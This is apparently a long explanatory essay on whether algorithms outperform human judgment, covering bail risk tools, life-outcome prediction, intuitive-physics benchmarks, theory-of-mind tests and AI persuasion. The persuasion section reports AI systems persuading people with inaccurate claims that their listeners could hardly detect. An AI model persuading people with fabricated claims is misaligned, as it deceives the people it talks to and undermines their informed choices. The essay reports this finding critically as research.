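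*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what researchers can establish when judges know things that the records omit. For some measures of error, it derives only a range of possible results, which can be very wide. In the earlier example, anywhere from none to all of the 100 jailed defendants might have offended if released, so without further assumptions the swap might prevent 35 offences or add 65.

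A researcher can narrow this to a single number by assuming that judges' choices among defendants with the same file had nothing to do with risk, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Anyone who believes that judges have private information about risk would reject the first assumption. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) similarly points out that the methods for filling in the missing outcomes all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify from the data.

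### A trial in Utah

A randomised trial in four Utah counties avoided part of this difficulty. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases in which judges made the first decision about release after an arrest. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only for a randomly chosen group of defendants. The PSA is a widely used set of risk scores based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history.

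The judge held no hearing. She read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal records she chose to look up online. The researchers obtained these materials, so they could see nearly everything she had seen. This makes it much more reasonable to assume that two defendants who look alike in the data also looked alike to her.

The trial is also a poor test of what judges can learn in a courtroom, because the Utah judges never saw the defendant or heard from a lawyer. Like the people in many lens model studies, they had little chance to use information that a formula lacked. Even if the score predicted better than they did, a judge who meets the defendant might do better than the score.

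The raw results show how easy such data are to misread. Judges were much harsher than the PSA. In the group without the score, 52.7 percent of cases were ones where the judge required cash bail and the PSA would have recommended release without it. Of those defendants, 14.0 percent had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those whom both the judge and the PSA would have released.

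This figure does not prove that judges saw dangers the score missed. Cash bail may itself have raised it, for instance because some defendants lost their jobs while in jail. Time in jail could also have lowered it, since the study did not count new offences during detention. Imai and colleagues warn that we cannot tell from these raw figures how often judges decide correctly or how accurate the PSA is.

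Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in the wider research comparing algorithms with human predictions. Experiments can give algorithms and people the same task, but they leave out much of what a real judge would know. In studies of actual court decisions, the judges had that information, but some outcomes are missing.

### How accurate the tools in use are

The algorithm in the New York study was built for research, and most courts use something simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA appears to use weights from an ordinary statistical model, rounded to whole numbers. A result about the New York algorithm therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the scores judges see.

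Their review reports how well six pretrial tools, including the PSA and a commercial product called COMPAS, separate people who go on to offend from people who don't. The usual measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who offended than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, so they ranked the wrong person higher in roughly three of every ten pairs.

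COMPAS uses more than 130 variables, and courts have consulted it for over a million defendants. Yet according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts crime no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. One crime-prediction algorithm may be much more accurate than human intuition while another is no more accurate at all.

### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Better software might improve these scores, or the files might contain too little information for anyone to predict much better. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how accurately better methods could predict outcomes from unusually rich data. Researchers had followed thousands of families, many with unmarried parents, since the birth of a child around 2000, collecting information at the birth and again when the child was one, three, five and nine.

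In a study published in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave these data to 160 teams and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The researchers kept some families' outcomes secret and used them to score the predictions.

None of the teams predicted well. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors, although some teams used sophisticated machine learning and thousands of variables. Sunstein, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, notes that the teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth. This suggests that the data contained little predictive information and that the teams had found most of it.

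A high percentage of correct answers can hide a failure to identify rare cases. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6 percent of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction. A program that predicted no evictions would be right about 94 percent of those families but useless to anyone trying to help the evicted ones. Similarly, if few defendants offend while on bail, a program that predicted no offenses would be right about most defendants.

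Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why prediction had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They think the causes they found may apply broadly. An earlier experiment by Salganik, Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds, which Sunstein describes in his Blog of the APA lecture, illustrates one way luck can defeat prediction. The researchers let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs. Half chose what to download on their own. The other half were split into eight groups and could see how often their group had downloaded each song.

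The same song could become a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on what the first few listeners happened to like. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did very badly elsewhere. But nobody could have predicted a typical song's success by studying the song. A defendant's next year may depend on similar accidents, such as whether an old friend calls or a job falls through, and neither a judge nor an algorithm can find those in his file.

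The Fragile Families results weaken the case for deferring to algorithms, because an algorithm that barely improves on a four-variable formula gives people little reason to defer to it. The results don't show that people would have done better than the teams, since no group of social workers made predictions for comparison.

Some outcomes may still become more predictable with different data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) found that language models predicted people's cognitive ability and education from their childhood essays about as well as, or better than, expert assessments or genetic data. The essay writers were all born in Britain in 1958, however, and the study acknowledges that the results may not apply to today's pupils.

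### When the cases or the people change

Any prediction system learns from past cases, so it may become less accurate when conditions change. The New York algorithm learned from people arrested between 2008 and 2013. In 2020 the state ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so judges there now make bail decisions about a different mix of defendants. Defendants' behaviour may also change. If a court starts sending text reminders and fewer people miss hearings as a result, an algorithm trained on the old records will overstate that risk until someone retrains it.

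A tool may also be unable to assess some of the people who come before the court. Utah's software could not read certain out-of-state criminal records, so it could not produce a PSA for people who had them. The trial left these people out, though judges still had to decide whether to release them.

People can also adapt to a prediction. Sunstein gives the example of financial markets, where traders act on a good forecast as soon as they have it, which moves prices and makes the forecast less reliable or even worthless. Bail scores that depend on age and past convictions are harder to manipulate, because a defendant can't change either. But if a score gave credit for having a job, defence lawyers would soon learn to bring letters from employers, including some from friends willing to exaggerate. The letters would then be weaker evidence of who was likely to return to court, and the tool's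 accuracy on old data would no longer be a good guide to its accuracy on new cases.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of algorithms can reply that human judges have all of these problems too. A judge doesn't find out what the people she jailed would have done. Her experience comes from past defendants, and it can go out of date like any training data. Defendants can also manipulate her, as a man tries to do when he wears a borrowed suit to his hearing. And she can't foresee the lucky or unlucky accidents that the 160 teams failed to predict.

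People also rarely measure how well judges predict, and a judge may work for decades without anyone calculating her error rate. Researchers can test an algorithm on thousands of old cases before any court uses it, and again when the population changes. The weaknesses in the New York study became visible because researchers tried to measure both the judges and the algorithm. The study also showed that judges were releasing almost half of the people in the highest-risk group.

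The reply is strong against anyone who treats the unaided judge as the safe choice. Conversable Economist says its writer would prefer an algorithm if someone he loved faced a bail decision and he didn't know who the judge would be. Not knowing the judge matters because, in the article he discusses, Sunstein cites work in which algorithms outperformed 90 percent of bail judges but the top 10 percent outperformed the algorithms, apparently by using private information well. A defendant should probably choose one of those judges if he can, but he usually can't, and the court may not know which judges they are.

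Sunstein also cautions that the typical gain is modest, as it was in the older comparisons with clinicians. A small gain can still help many people in a system that handles millions of cases.

Judges also don't know what the people they jail would have done if released, but that doesn't make the algorithm's estimates of their risk correct. The consequences of an error can also differ. If judges misread a certain kind of defendant, some will probably release him and others will jail him, whereas a city that follows one algorithm will make the same mistake with every defendant of that kind.

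A court could test the uncertain estimates on a small scale. It could release a randomly chosen share of the defendants whom the algorithm rates as low risk but whom judges would normally jail, and record how many offend. If about 10 percent did, as the algorithm predicted, the court would have good reason to release more people like them. If 40 percent did, the court would have learned that the judges knew something that was not in the file.

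## How well machines understand the physical world

Driving requires knowledge of how objects move, unlike predicting who will miss a court date. When a ball rolls out from between parked cars, a driver brakes in case a child follows it. A carer uses the same knowledge when he moves a cup back from the edge of a tray. Adults do this so easily that they rarely think of it as prediction, but the second premise of the outperformance argument covers these decisions too.

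### What people grasp, and how psychologists know

Children expect certain things of objects from very early on. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, list four of these expectations:

- Permanence: an object still exists when it is out of sight.
- Immutability: it keeps its shape and structure.
- Continuity: it moves along an unbroken path.
- Solidity: it can't pass through another object.

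Babies can't describe what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a researcher shows infants two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible. If the infants look longer at the impossible scene, the researcher infers that they expected something else. Infants a few months old know something about physical support. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which infants this age looked longer when a precariously perched box failed to fall.

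A baby might also stare at a scene just because it looks more interesting. Researchers reduce this risk by first showing infants ordinary versions of the scene until they get used to them. Looking time is still a coarse measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which the time infants spent looking at particular parts of a scene revealed a reaction that their total looking time did not.

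Predicting whether a leaning stack of blocks will fall takes more than these basic expectations. In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people run rough simulations in their heads, much as a video game calculates how its objects move. On this theory, someone who can't see each block's position exactly simulates several slightly different versions of the stack, and judges that it will fall if most of them collapse. People should therefore err mostly when a stack is close to its tipping point, where a small misjudgement of position changes the outcome. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, note that people's systematic errors resemble the noise in such simulations. They also describe a rival view that people can make many of these judgements from visible cues, without simulating anything.

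### Can a machine learn it from video?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that the machine learning systems of the time lacked the understanding of objects and people that children have early in life. They thought this understanding helps children learn from few examples, and that machines would need something like it, whether engineers built it in or the machines learned it.

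Some researchers replied that a general-purpose system could learn intuitive physics by watching. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with V-JEPA, a model that Meta's researchers trained on ordinary video. They hid parts of each video and had the model predict what was missing. An encoder turned the video into a more abstract description, and another part of the model predicted the description of the hidden section rather than every pixel.

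Garrido and colleagues then adapted the infant experiments. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured how far its predictions were from what came next. V-JEPA got a pair right if its error was larger for the impossible video. It got 98 percent of pairs right in a test called IntPhys, but only 66 and 62 percent in two others, where guessing would score 50. A version that learned from just one week of video still did better than chance. They concluded that a machine can learn intuitive physics without any built-in knowledge of objects.

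On one of the harder tests, however, V-JEPA did not significantly outperform an untrained network at detecting violations of solidity or impossible collisions. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, takes the more doubtful view that visual data alone may not be enough.

Bordes and colleagues, who also work at Meta, built a harder test, IntPhys 2, because V-JEPA had scored almost perfectly on the old one. It has 1,416 videos in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the two possible videos, the ball either hits a brick and changes course or, with no brick there, rolls straight on. The two impossible videos swap the endings, so the ball either passes through the brick or changes course with nothing in its way. A model has to relate the brick to the ball's motion, because neither alone shows whether a video is possible.

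People judged 96.4 percent of the main set correctly, by majority vote among three viewers. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 percent, although Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several runs. The earlier V-JEPA scored 54 percent, down from 98 percent on the old test.

Work from 2026 has raised these scores only a little. Several teams trained small classifiers, called probes, to test whether a video model's internal descriptions contain the answer even if its prediction errors don't reveal it. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58 percent for a large version of V-JEPA 2, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55 to 68 percent for every model it tested. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports up to 78 percent for V-JEPA 2. But some of that paper's other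 probes score as low as 35 percent, well under the 50 percent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the paper probably scores answers differently.

A model can also score well on this kind of test without detecting the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event happened in another set of 150 video pairs. They tested a small V-JEPA model they had trained on recordings from cameras worn by young children. Early in training, the model's prediction errors, averaged over the whole scene, gave the right answer for 66 pairs. For 19 of those, the errors at the impossible event itself favoured the wrong video. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training.

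### What the newest models can do

IntPhys 2 tests whether a machine can tell if an event was possible. For decisions, it matters more whether a machine can predict what will happen next, and some machines now do this about as well as people. Li and colleagues used the Physion test, in which a viewer sees about a second and a half of video and predicts whether two objects will touch. V-JEPA 2, with a classifier trained on about 8,000 examples, was right 73.2 percent of the time. People were right 74.2 percent of the time, so human intuition is also far from perfect at this task.

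The model and the people made different mistakes. V-JEPA 2 did about 12 points better than people on scenes of linked objects and about 10 points worse on dominoes. Its answer differed from the human majority's on 26.4 percent of the videos, whereas the majority answers of two random halves of the human group differed on only 4.8 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely on visible cues while people mentally simulate the scene, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

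Programs that generate video do far worse. A video world model takes an image and produces a clip of what happens next, and developers promote such models as simulators in which robots can practise. Luo and colleagues gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of the point where it falls off a table and the same box just past that point. A model had to predict both outcomes correctly, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 18.3 percent. Two models designed for robotics scored 8.0 and 6.3 percent.

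The models scored below chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both images. When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model's score rose to 73.7 percent, so it could often depict the outcome but couldn't predict it from the image.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a multimodal model that takes in images and answers in words, did much better on the same images. It was right about both images in 87.3 percent of the everyday scenes, compared with 31.3 percent for the best video model. Most of these images were edited photographs or staged synthetic stills, not footage of real events. Luo and colleagues then moved simulated objects across their tipping points in small steps. Argon's accuracy was only 38 percent just beside the tipping point and did not pass 90 percent until eleven steps away.

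When Argon could write and run code to measure distances in each image, it made three errors in 480 images. So at least one AI system can now tell whether a box will fall. Measuring with code may not count as intuition, but a carer's employer would only want the answer to be right and to come in time.

What happens to the box depends on one quantity that anyone can measure in the picture. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests longer chains of events. In one drawing, a ball topples two rows of dominoes, and a second ball drops into the bucket of a spiked seesaw above a person. The seesaw tips and kills the person. In the other drawing of the pair, the counterweight is slightly wider, so the seesaw doesn't tip and the person lives. The two drawings in each of the 427 pairs differ in one such detail, which determines whether one person survives.

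OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were right about that person 75 percent of the time, and four Claude models from Anthropic were right 57 to 61 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent. No model correctly predicted everyone's fate in both drawings for more than 40 percent of the pairs. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates barely helped the Claude models that Ferrara tested this way, so misreading the picture was not the main problem. When he wrote out the deciding calculation and the numbers it needed, the OpenAI and Anthropic models reached 80 to 88 percent. They could mostly do the calculation but did not set it up on their own. *PhysVista* (2026) found a similar gap, with models better at perceiving a scene than at predicting how it would change.

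The Claude models worked without tools, so they might do better if they could run a simulation. Ferrara's results show that current models are unreliable at such chains. He did not test people, who might find these puzzles hard too, so his results don't show that people are better at them.

### Which decisions depend on it

Predicting whether a borrower will repay doesn't require knowing how objects fall, so none of these results counts against a credit algorithm. Reading a scan is similar, because the program looks for signs of disease in a still image. A hospital could reasonably trust a program to find a tumour on a scan without trusting it to guide the biopsy needle, since the needle bends and the tissue shifts as the surgeon pushes.

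Driving, surgery, care work and emergency response all depend on intuitive physics to some degree. A driver has to judge whether the ladder on the van ahead is coming loose. A carer has to notice when an old man reaching for his slippers is about to tip forward. The fire commanders Klein studied had to sense when a floor was about to give way, often from slight cues and with no time to calculate.

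The tests are an imperfect guide to these jobs. A car with sensors that measure distance and speed has information that a still image lacks, and Argon's results suggest that good measurements can solve much of the problem. But when Luo and colleagues had an AI system rebuild each scene in a physics simulator, it took about ten minutes per image, which is fast enough for planning tomorrow's surgery but too slow for driving. To show that the second premise holds for driving, a developer would have to compare the system with human drivers in similar traffic. A good result there would be weak evidence about care work, where the machine has to handle blankets, soup and frail people.

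### Whether anyone can see the failures coming

An employer can plan more easily for a machine that fails often and in known circumstances than for one that works for months and then does something no person would do. The video world models fail so often that a developer can discover the weakness with a few hundred pairs of images. The danger is that someone will train a robot in such a simulator without checking. If the simulated cup stays on the table wherever the robot puts it, the training won't teach the robot to keep cups away from the edge.

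Argon's errors are less frequent and cluster around tipping points, which makes them fairly easy to guard against. A care robot doesn't need to know exactly when a cup will fall if it moves every cup near the edge of a table. A wide safety margin like this is harder to use where too much caution also does harm, as when a surgeon has to cut close to an artery to remove a whole tumour.

Luo and Ferrara also deliberately chose scenes close to a tipping point, so the error rates they report are much higher than a machine's would be over an ordinary day. Suppose one cup in a thousand is close to falling and a robot misjudges half of those. It will be wrong about one cup in two thousand, and the people around it may stop watching long before it makes a mistake. In a nursing home, such a mistake would look like a rare accident, even though the weakness behind it is obvious in the laboratory.

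A machine's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In Ferrara's test, the four Claude models put the person's chance of dying at 80 percent or more, or at 20 percent or less, in 63 to 76 percent of the drawings. Only about 60 percent of those confident predictions were right. A supervisor's sense of which cases are difficult may not help much either. Li and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the videos that people found hard and those that V-JEPA 2 got wrong, and the models were often confident where people were split. Someone who checks the machine only in cases that look difficult to her would miss many of its errors. The machine could still be useful as an adviser, because it does not always struggle with the same cases as people.

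## How well machines understand people and social situations

The second premise of the outperformance argument requires machines to be good at working out what people believe and want, because carers, recruiters, social workers and judges all have to do this. For example, an old man in a nursing home who pushes his soup away may be full, may be annoyed with the carer, or may believe that someone has crushed tablets into it. The carer has to guess which before she can decide whether to clear the bowl, apologise or show him the tablets still in their packet.

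Understanding people can mean answering questions about what someone believes, predicting what they will do, or treating them well. These abilities don't always go together. A person can explain the motives of everyone at a dinner and still insult the host. Most tests of machines measure only one of these abilities, so a good result is weak evidence that a machine has the others.

### Answering questions about minds

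Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to other people and to use these to explain their behaviour. Psychologists usually test it in children with the false-belief test. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, but a child who doesn't separate Sally's mistaken belief from what the child knows will say the box.

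In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 40 such stories to a series of language models. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent of them, about as many as seven-year-olds do, and that GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Bubeck and colleagues went further, crediting GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind" (quoted in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025).

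Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the story by saying Sam believed the bag held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent. The probability was 98 percent in a version where Sam could not read, and 87 percent in one where she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

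Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right and fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski made his test much stricter after reviewers criticised it. In the revised preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each task had eight versions of a story, including some in which the character knows the truth. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly. The version of GPT-3.5 that had solved 90 percent of the earlier tasks now solved 20 percent. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, matching six-year-olds, and the paper as published in 2024 gives the same figure. In one of the new controls, a cousin tells Sam what is really in the bag. GPT-4 got this right almost every time, although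 GPT-3.5 had failed when the story was changed in a very similar way. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) still wanted researchers to rule out other explanations, such as learned associations, as they do when testing animals.

None of these studies gave the altered stories to adults. But Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave them to 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), and those people also failed half of the alterations. That weakens Ullman's argument somewhat, because nobody would conclude that they lack a theory of mind.

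Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on false beliefs, irony, hints, misdirection and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually said the story didn't make this clear. The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 correctly answered every time that she didn't. LLaMA2, a weaker model, had beaten people on the original question, but apparently only because it tended to assume that people didn't know, whatever the story was about.

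All of these models are now old. Newer ones do well on written stories, but their scores vary widely. On one measure in *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 on false-belief stories and GPT-5 scored 89, while the smaller Gemma-3 27B scored 48. A court or hospital can therefore learn little about the language model it buys from another model's result.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Google that avoids familiar stories. Two copies of a model play a game in which they must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. If one is a nurse and the other a chef, the list might be "bandage," "saucepan," "gloves" and "house." When each player knows the other's profession, both should choose "gloves," which suits both jobs. When only the nurse knows, she should choose "saucepan," because the chef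 has no reason to think of bandages or gloves. When neither knows, both should choose "house," a common word unrelated to either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected nearly every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew the other's profession, both players chose the expected word in only 20 to 30 percent of games for most of the other 13 models. When neither player knew, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Models often failed by treating information they had as if the other player had it too, the same mistake young children make about Sally.

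The game has weaknesses as a test of understanding people. Gemini both wrote and played the scenarios, which may have helped it, and each model had to anticipate a copy of itself. The researchers also decided in advance which word was right, without checking whether people would choose it.

### Reading people on video

A story's writer has already selected the facts that matter. A carer or a judge has to notice them in somebody's face, voice or movements, and machines are clearly worse at this than at reading stories.

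*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) tested how well people and AI systems could predict from video whether someone would interact with a robot. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with penalties for missed interactions and false alarms. Five human viewers averaged 0.77, and the best scored 0.90. The models that interpret images and language did worse. Four people who saw only a moving outline of the body's joints averaged 0.57, which still beat every model trained on that kind of data. The human groups were tiny and some of the models were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

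An earlier test also showed people as moving dots. According to *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025), leading models of that year correctly identified social interactions between these figures 28 to 50 percent of the time, while guessing among the three answers would score 33 percent. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests that one reason is a lack of explicit information about where bodies are in three dimensions. Most vision models made social judgements more like people's once they had this information, so engineers may be able to fix part of the problem.

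The gap between models and people almost disappears on some tasks where people disagree with one another. *ReactionBench* (2026) tests how well models interpret viewers' reactions to videos. On a question with four options, the models were right between 26 and 51 percent of the time, so the worst was close to guessing. But in ranking reactions by intensity, Gemini put 58.5 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with only 60.7 percent for a human rater.

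Skill at reading people can also mislead. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's mugshot research, judges were reading appearances when they were more likely to release tidy defendants. A machine that never sees the defendant can't make that mistake, but it also can't detect that he is too confused to follow the hearing.

### Predicting what a particular person will do

A person can guess someone's beliefs correctly and still not know what she will do. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur to predict human choices and described it in *Nature* in 2025. They took a language model made by Meta and trained it further on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment.

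Kosinski told PsyPost, in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), that a language model might be good at this because behaviour comes from psychological processes. A program that predicts what people write, he argued, has to model those processes. Centaur's critics deny that successful prediction shows a program is modelling human psychology. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall a string of 256 digits, when most people manage about seven, so its good predictions did not come from a humanlike memory.

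That objection is serious for a psychologist who wants to explain the mind. It matters less to an employer who only wants to predict people's choices, as long as the new choices resemble those in the experiments. But a court that used such a program to estimate what a witness could have remembered would get a badly wrong answer, and it couldn't detect the error from the program's overall accuracy.

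People's behavior is also easier to predict in experiments than in everyday life. Participants usually choose between a few options many times in a row, and Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. A family court may need to predict whether a father will keep his promise to stop drinking, with perhaps only two earlier promises to go on, both made when he wasn't at risk of losing his son.

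Games against an opponent are somewhat closer to ordinary social life, because the other side reacts. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players, and it did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. Most of the other models earned less than people in the employment game. Having them predict the employer's choice before every move helped, but several still earned less than people.

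Making those predictions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round, even though it predicted the employer's choice less accurately than a coin toss would have. A good score in such a game is therefore weak evidence that the player understood its opponent. The opponents were also algorithms with fixed rules, whereas a real employer might act out of resentment or pity.

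### Acting well with people

A language model can know what to do in a social situation and still not do it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but each prefers a different composer. If they play repeatedly, the fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 could explain this when asked, but did not take turns when it played.

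In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether models that score better on theory of mind tests also have better conversations. They applied four methods of raising these scores to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. None of the methods reliably improved the help the models gave simulated users with mathematics, coding or editing. GPT-4o improved at counselling and emotional support, but two of the methods lowered the smaller Llama model's scores for safety and ethics. When 100 people talked to versions of the models about problems such as losing a job, many of the improvements were too slight for them to notice.

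Persuasion is the social skill on which machines have done best. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies in typed conversations with members of the British public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

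In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus. Their conversations raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while conversations with an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. People also rated the AI system as more empathetic than the canvassers.

Persuading people better than some of the world's best debaters is a social achievement, but it doesn't show that the AI systems understood those people especially well. The systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, though most people would do far worse. The number of checkable claims in a conversation largely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate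 claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

Persuading someone also doesn't require knowing what is good for her. The researchers chose which side the AI system argued for, and it would have argued the other side if they had asked. They counted a woman who gave away her whole bonus as a success whether she was glad to help or needed the pound for her bus fare. Nobody asked which outcome would have been best for her, so the experiment could not measure whether the system knew.

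The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

The most worrying finding for someone deciding whether to rely on a machine is that people in the study could hardly tell when their partner had made things up. A social worker who finds an AI system's account of a family convincing may be responding to its length, so her agreement is poor evidence that the system understood the family.

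### Whether accuracy is enough

Critics of machine authority argue that decisions about custody, hiring, sentencing and care require an understanding of people that a benchmark score may not show. A family judge has to work out whether a mother who keeps a child from the father does so out of spite or because she fears him. A model that has learned only the usual pattern of such cases will get the unusual ones wrong, as GPT-3.5 did with the transparent bag.

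Defenders can reply that a machine needs to be accurate but doesn't need humanlike intuition, since Dawes's formulas beat the experts without any understanding of minds. Kosinski similarly argues that even people who deny that language models have theory of mind might recognise the importance of machines that behave as if they had it.

Two defendants may each miss one hearing, one because he decided not to come and the other because he misread the date and arrived a day late. A formula that counts missed hearings gives both men the same score. It may still outperform the judge over a thousand cases, especially if real mix-ups are rare and judges often believe invented ones. A defender of the formula can fairly say that the judge's occasional insight doesn't make up for her usual errors.

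The court could also add a box to the form for the reason a defendant missed a hearing. A formula would probably weigh that information more consistently than a judge would. But before anyone can fill in the box, someone has to hear the defendant's explanation and decide whether to believe it. Dawes left that judgment to people. If a language model makes it instead, the system's accuracy depends on how well the model judges sincerity, and those who defend giving the system authority can no longer say that it doesn't need to understand minds.

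The reply is weaker when the court must decide the motive itself. A man who claimed a benefit he wasn't entitled to may have lied, which is fraud, or misread the form. Records show whether he missed a later hearing, but later events usually don't reveal what he believed when he signed. The author of a test can decide that Lisa didn't know about the curtains. Developers can compare a machine's verdicts with those of judges, but a machine that copied the judges' verdicts, including their mistakes, would get a perfect score.

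GPT-4's two answers about Lisa would suit different courts. A civil court usually asks what is more likely, and GPT-4 got that right. A criminal court has to be sure, so "the story doesn't make this clear" might be the better answer there, although it counted as an error in the test. The accuracy of the answer depends on which question the system's designer chooses.

A program that reliably told liars from confused applicants would be useful even if it didn't think as people do. But people came to trust the formulas because of their record of correct predictions, and there is hardly any such record for judgments of motive, whether made by machines or by judges. Researchers could start one with old cases in which a letter or a phone record later revealed what the person had known. There would be few of these cases and they might not be typical, but they would let researchers compare the error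 rates of the judges and the machine.

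## Why a better prediction is not yet a better decision

A judge who knows for certain that a man's risk of missing his hearing is 30 percent still has to decide what to do about it. So if a court compared error rates and found that its machine predicted better than every one of its judges, that would not show that the machine would make better decisions, contrary to the third premise of the outperformance argument.

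### Weighing the two mistakes

The judge can make two mistakes. She can jail a defendant who would have come to court, or release one who then misses his hearing. Let A be the harm of the first mistake (wrongful action), O the harm of the second (wrongful omission), and p the probability that the defendant will miss his hearing if she releases him.

Jailing him does needless harm only if he would have come, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Releasing him does harm only if he stays away, so its expected cost is p × O. Jail is the less harmful choice when

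p × O > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + O)

Suppose a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing his hearing if the judge releases him. If a missed hearing and a needless jailing are equally bad, the threshold for jailing him is 50 percent, and she should release him. If a missed hearing is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and she should jail him. The machine can estimate his risk from the records of past defendants, but those records don't show how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

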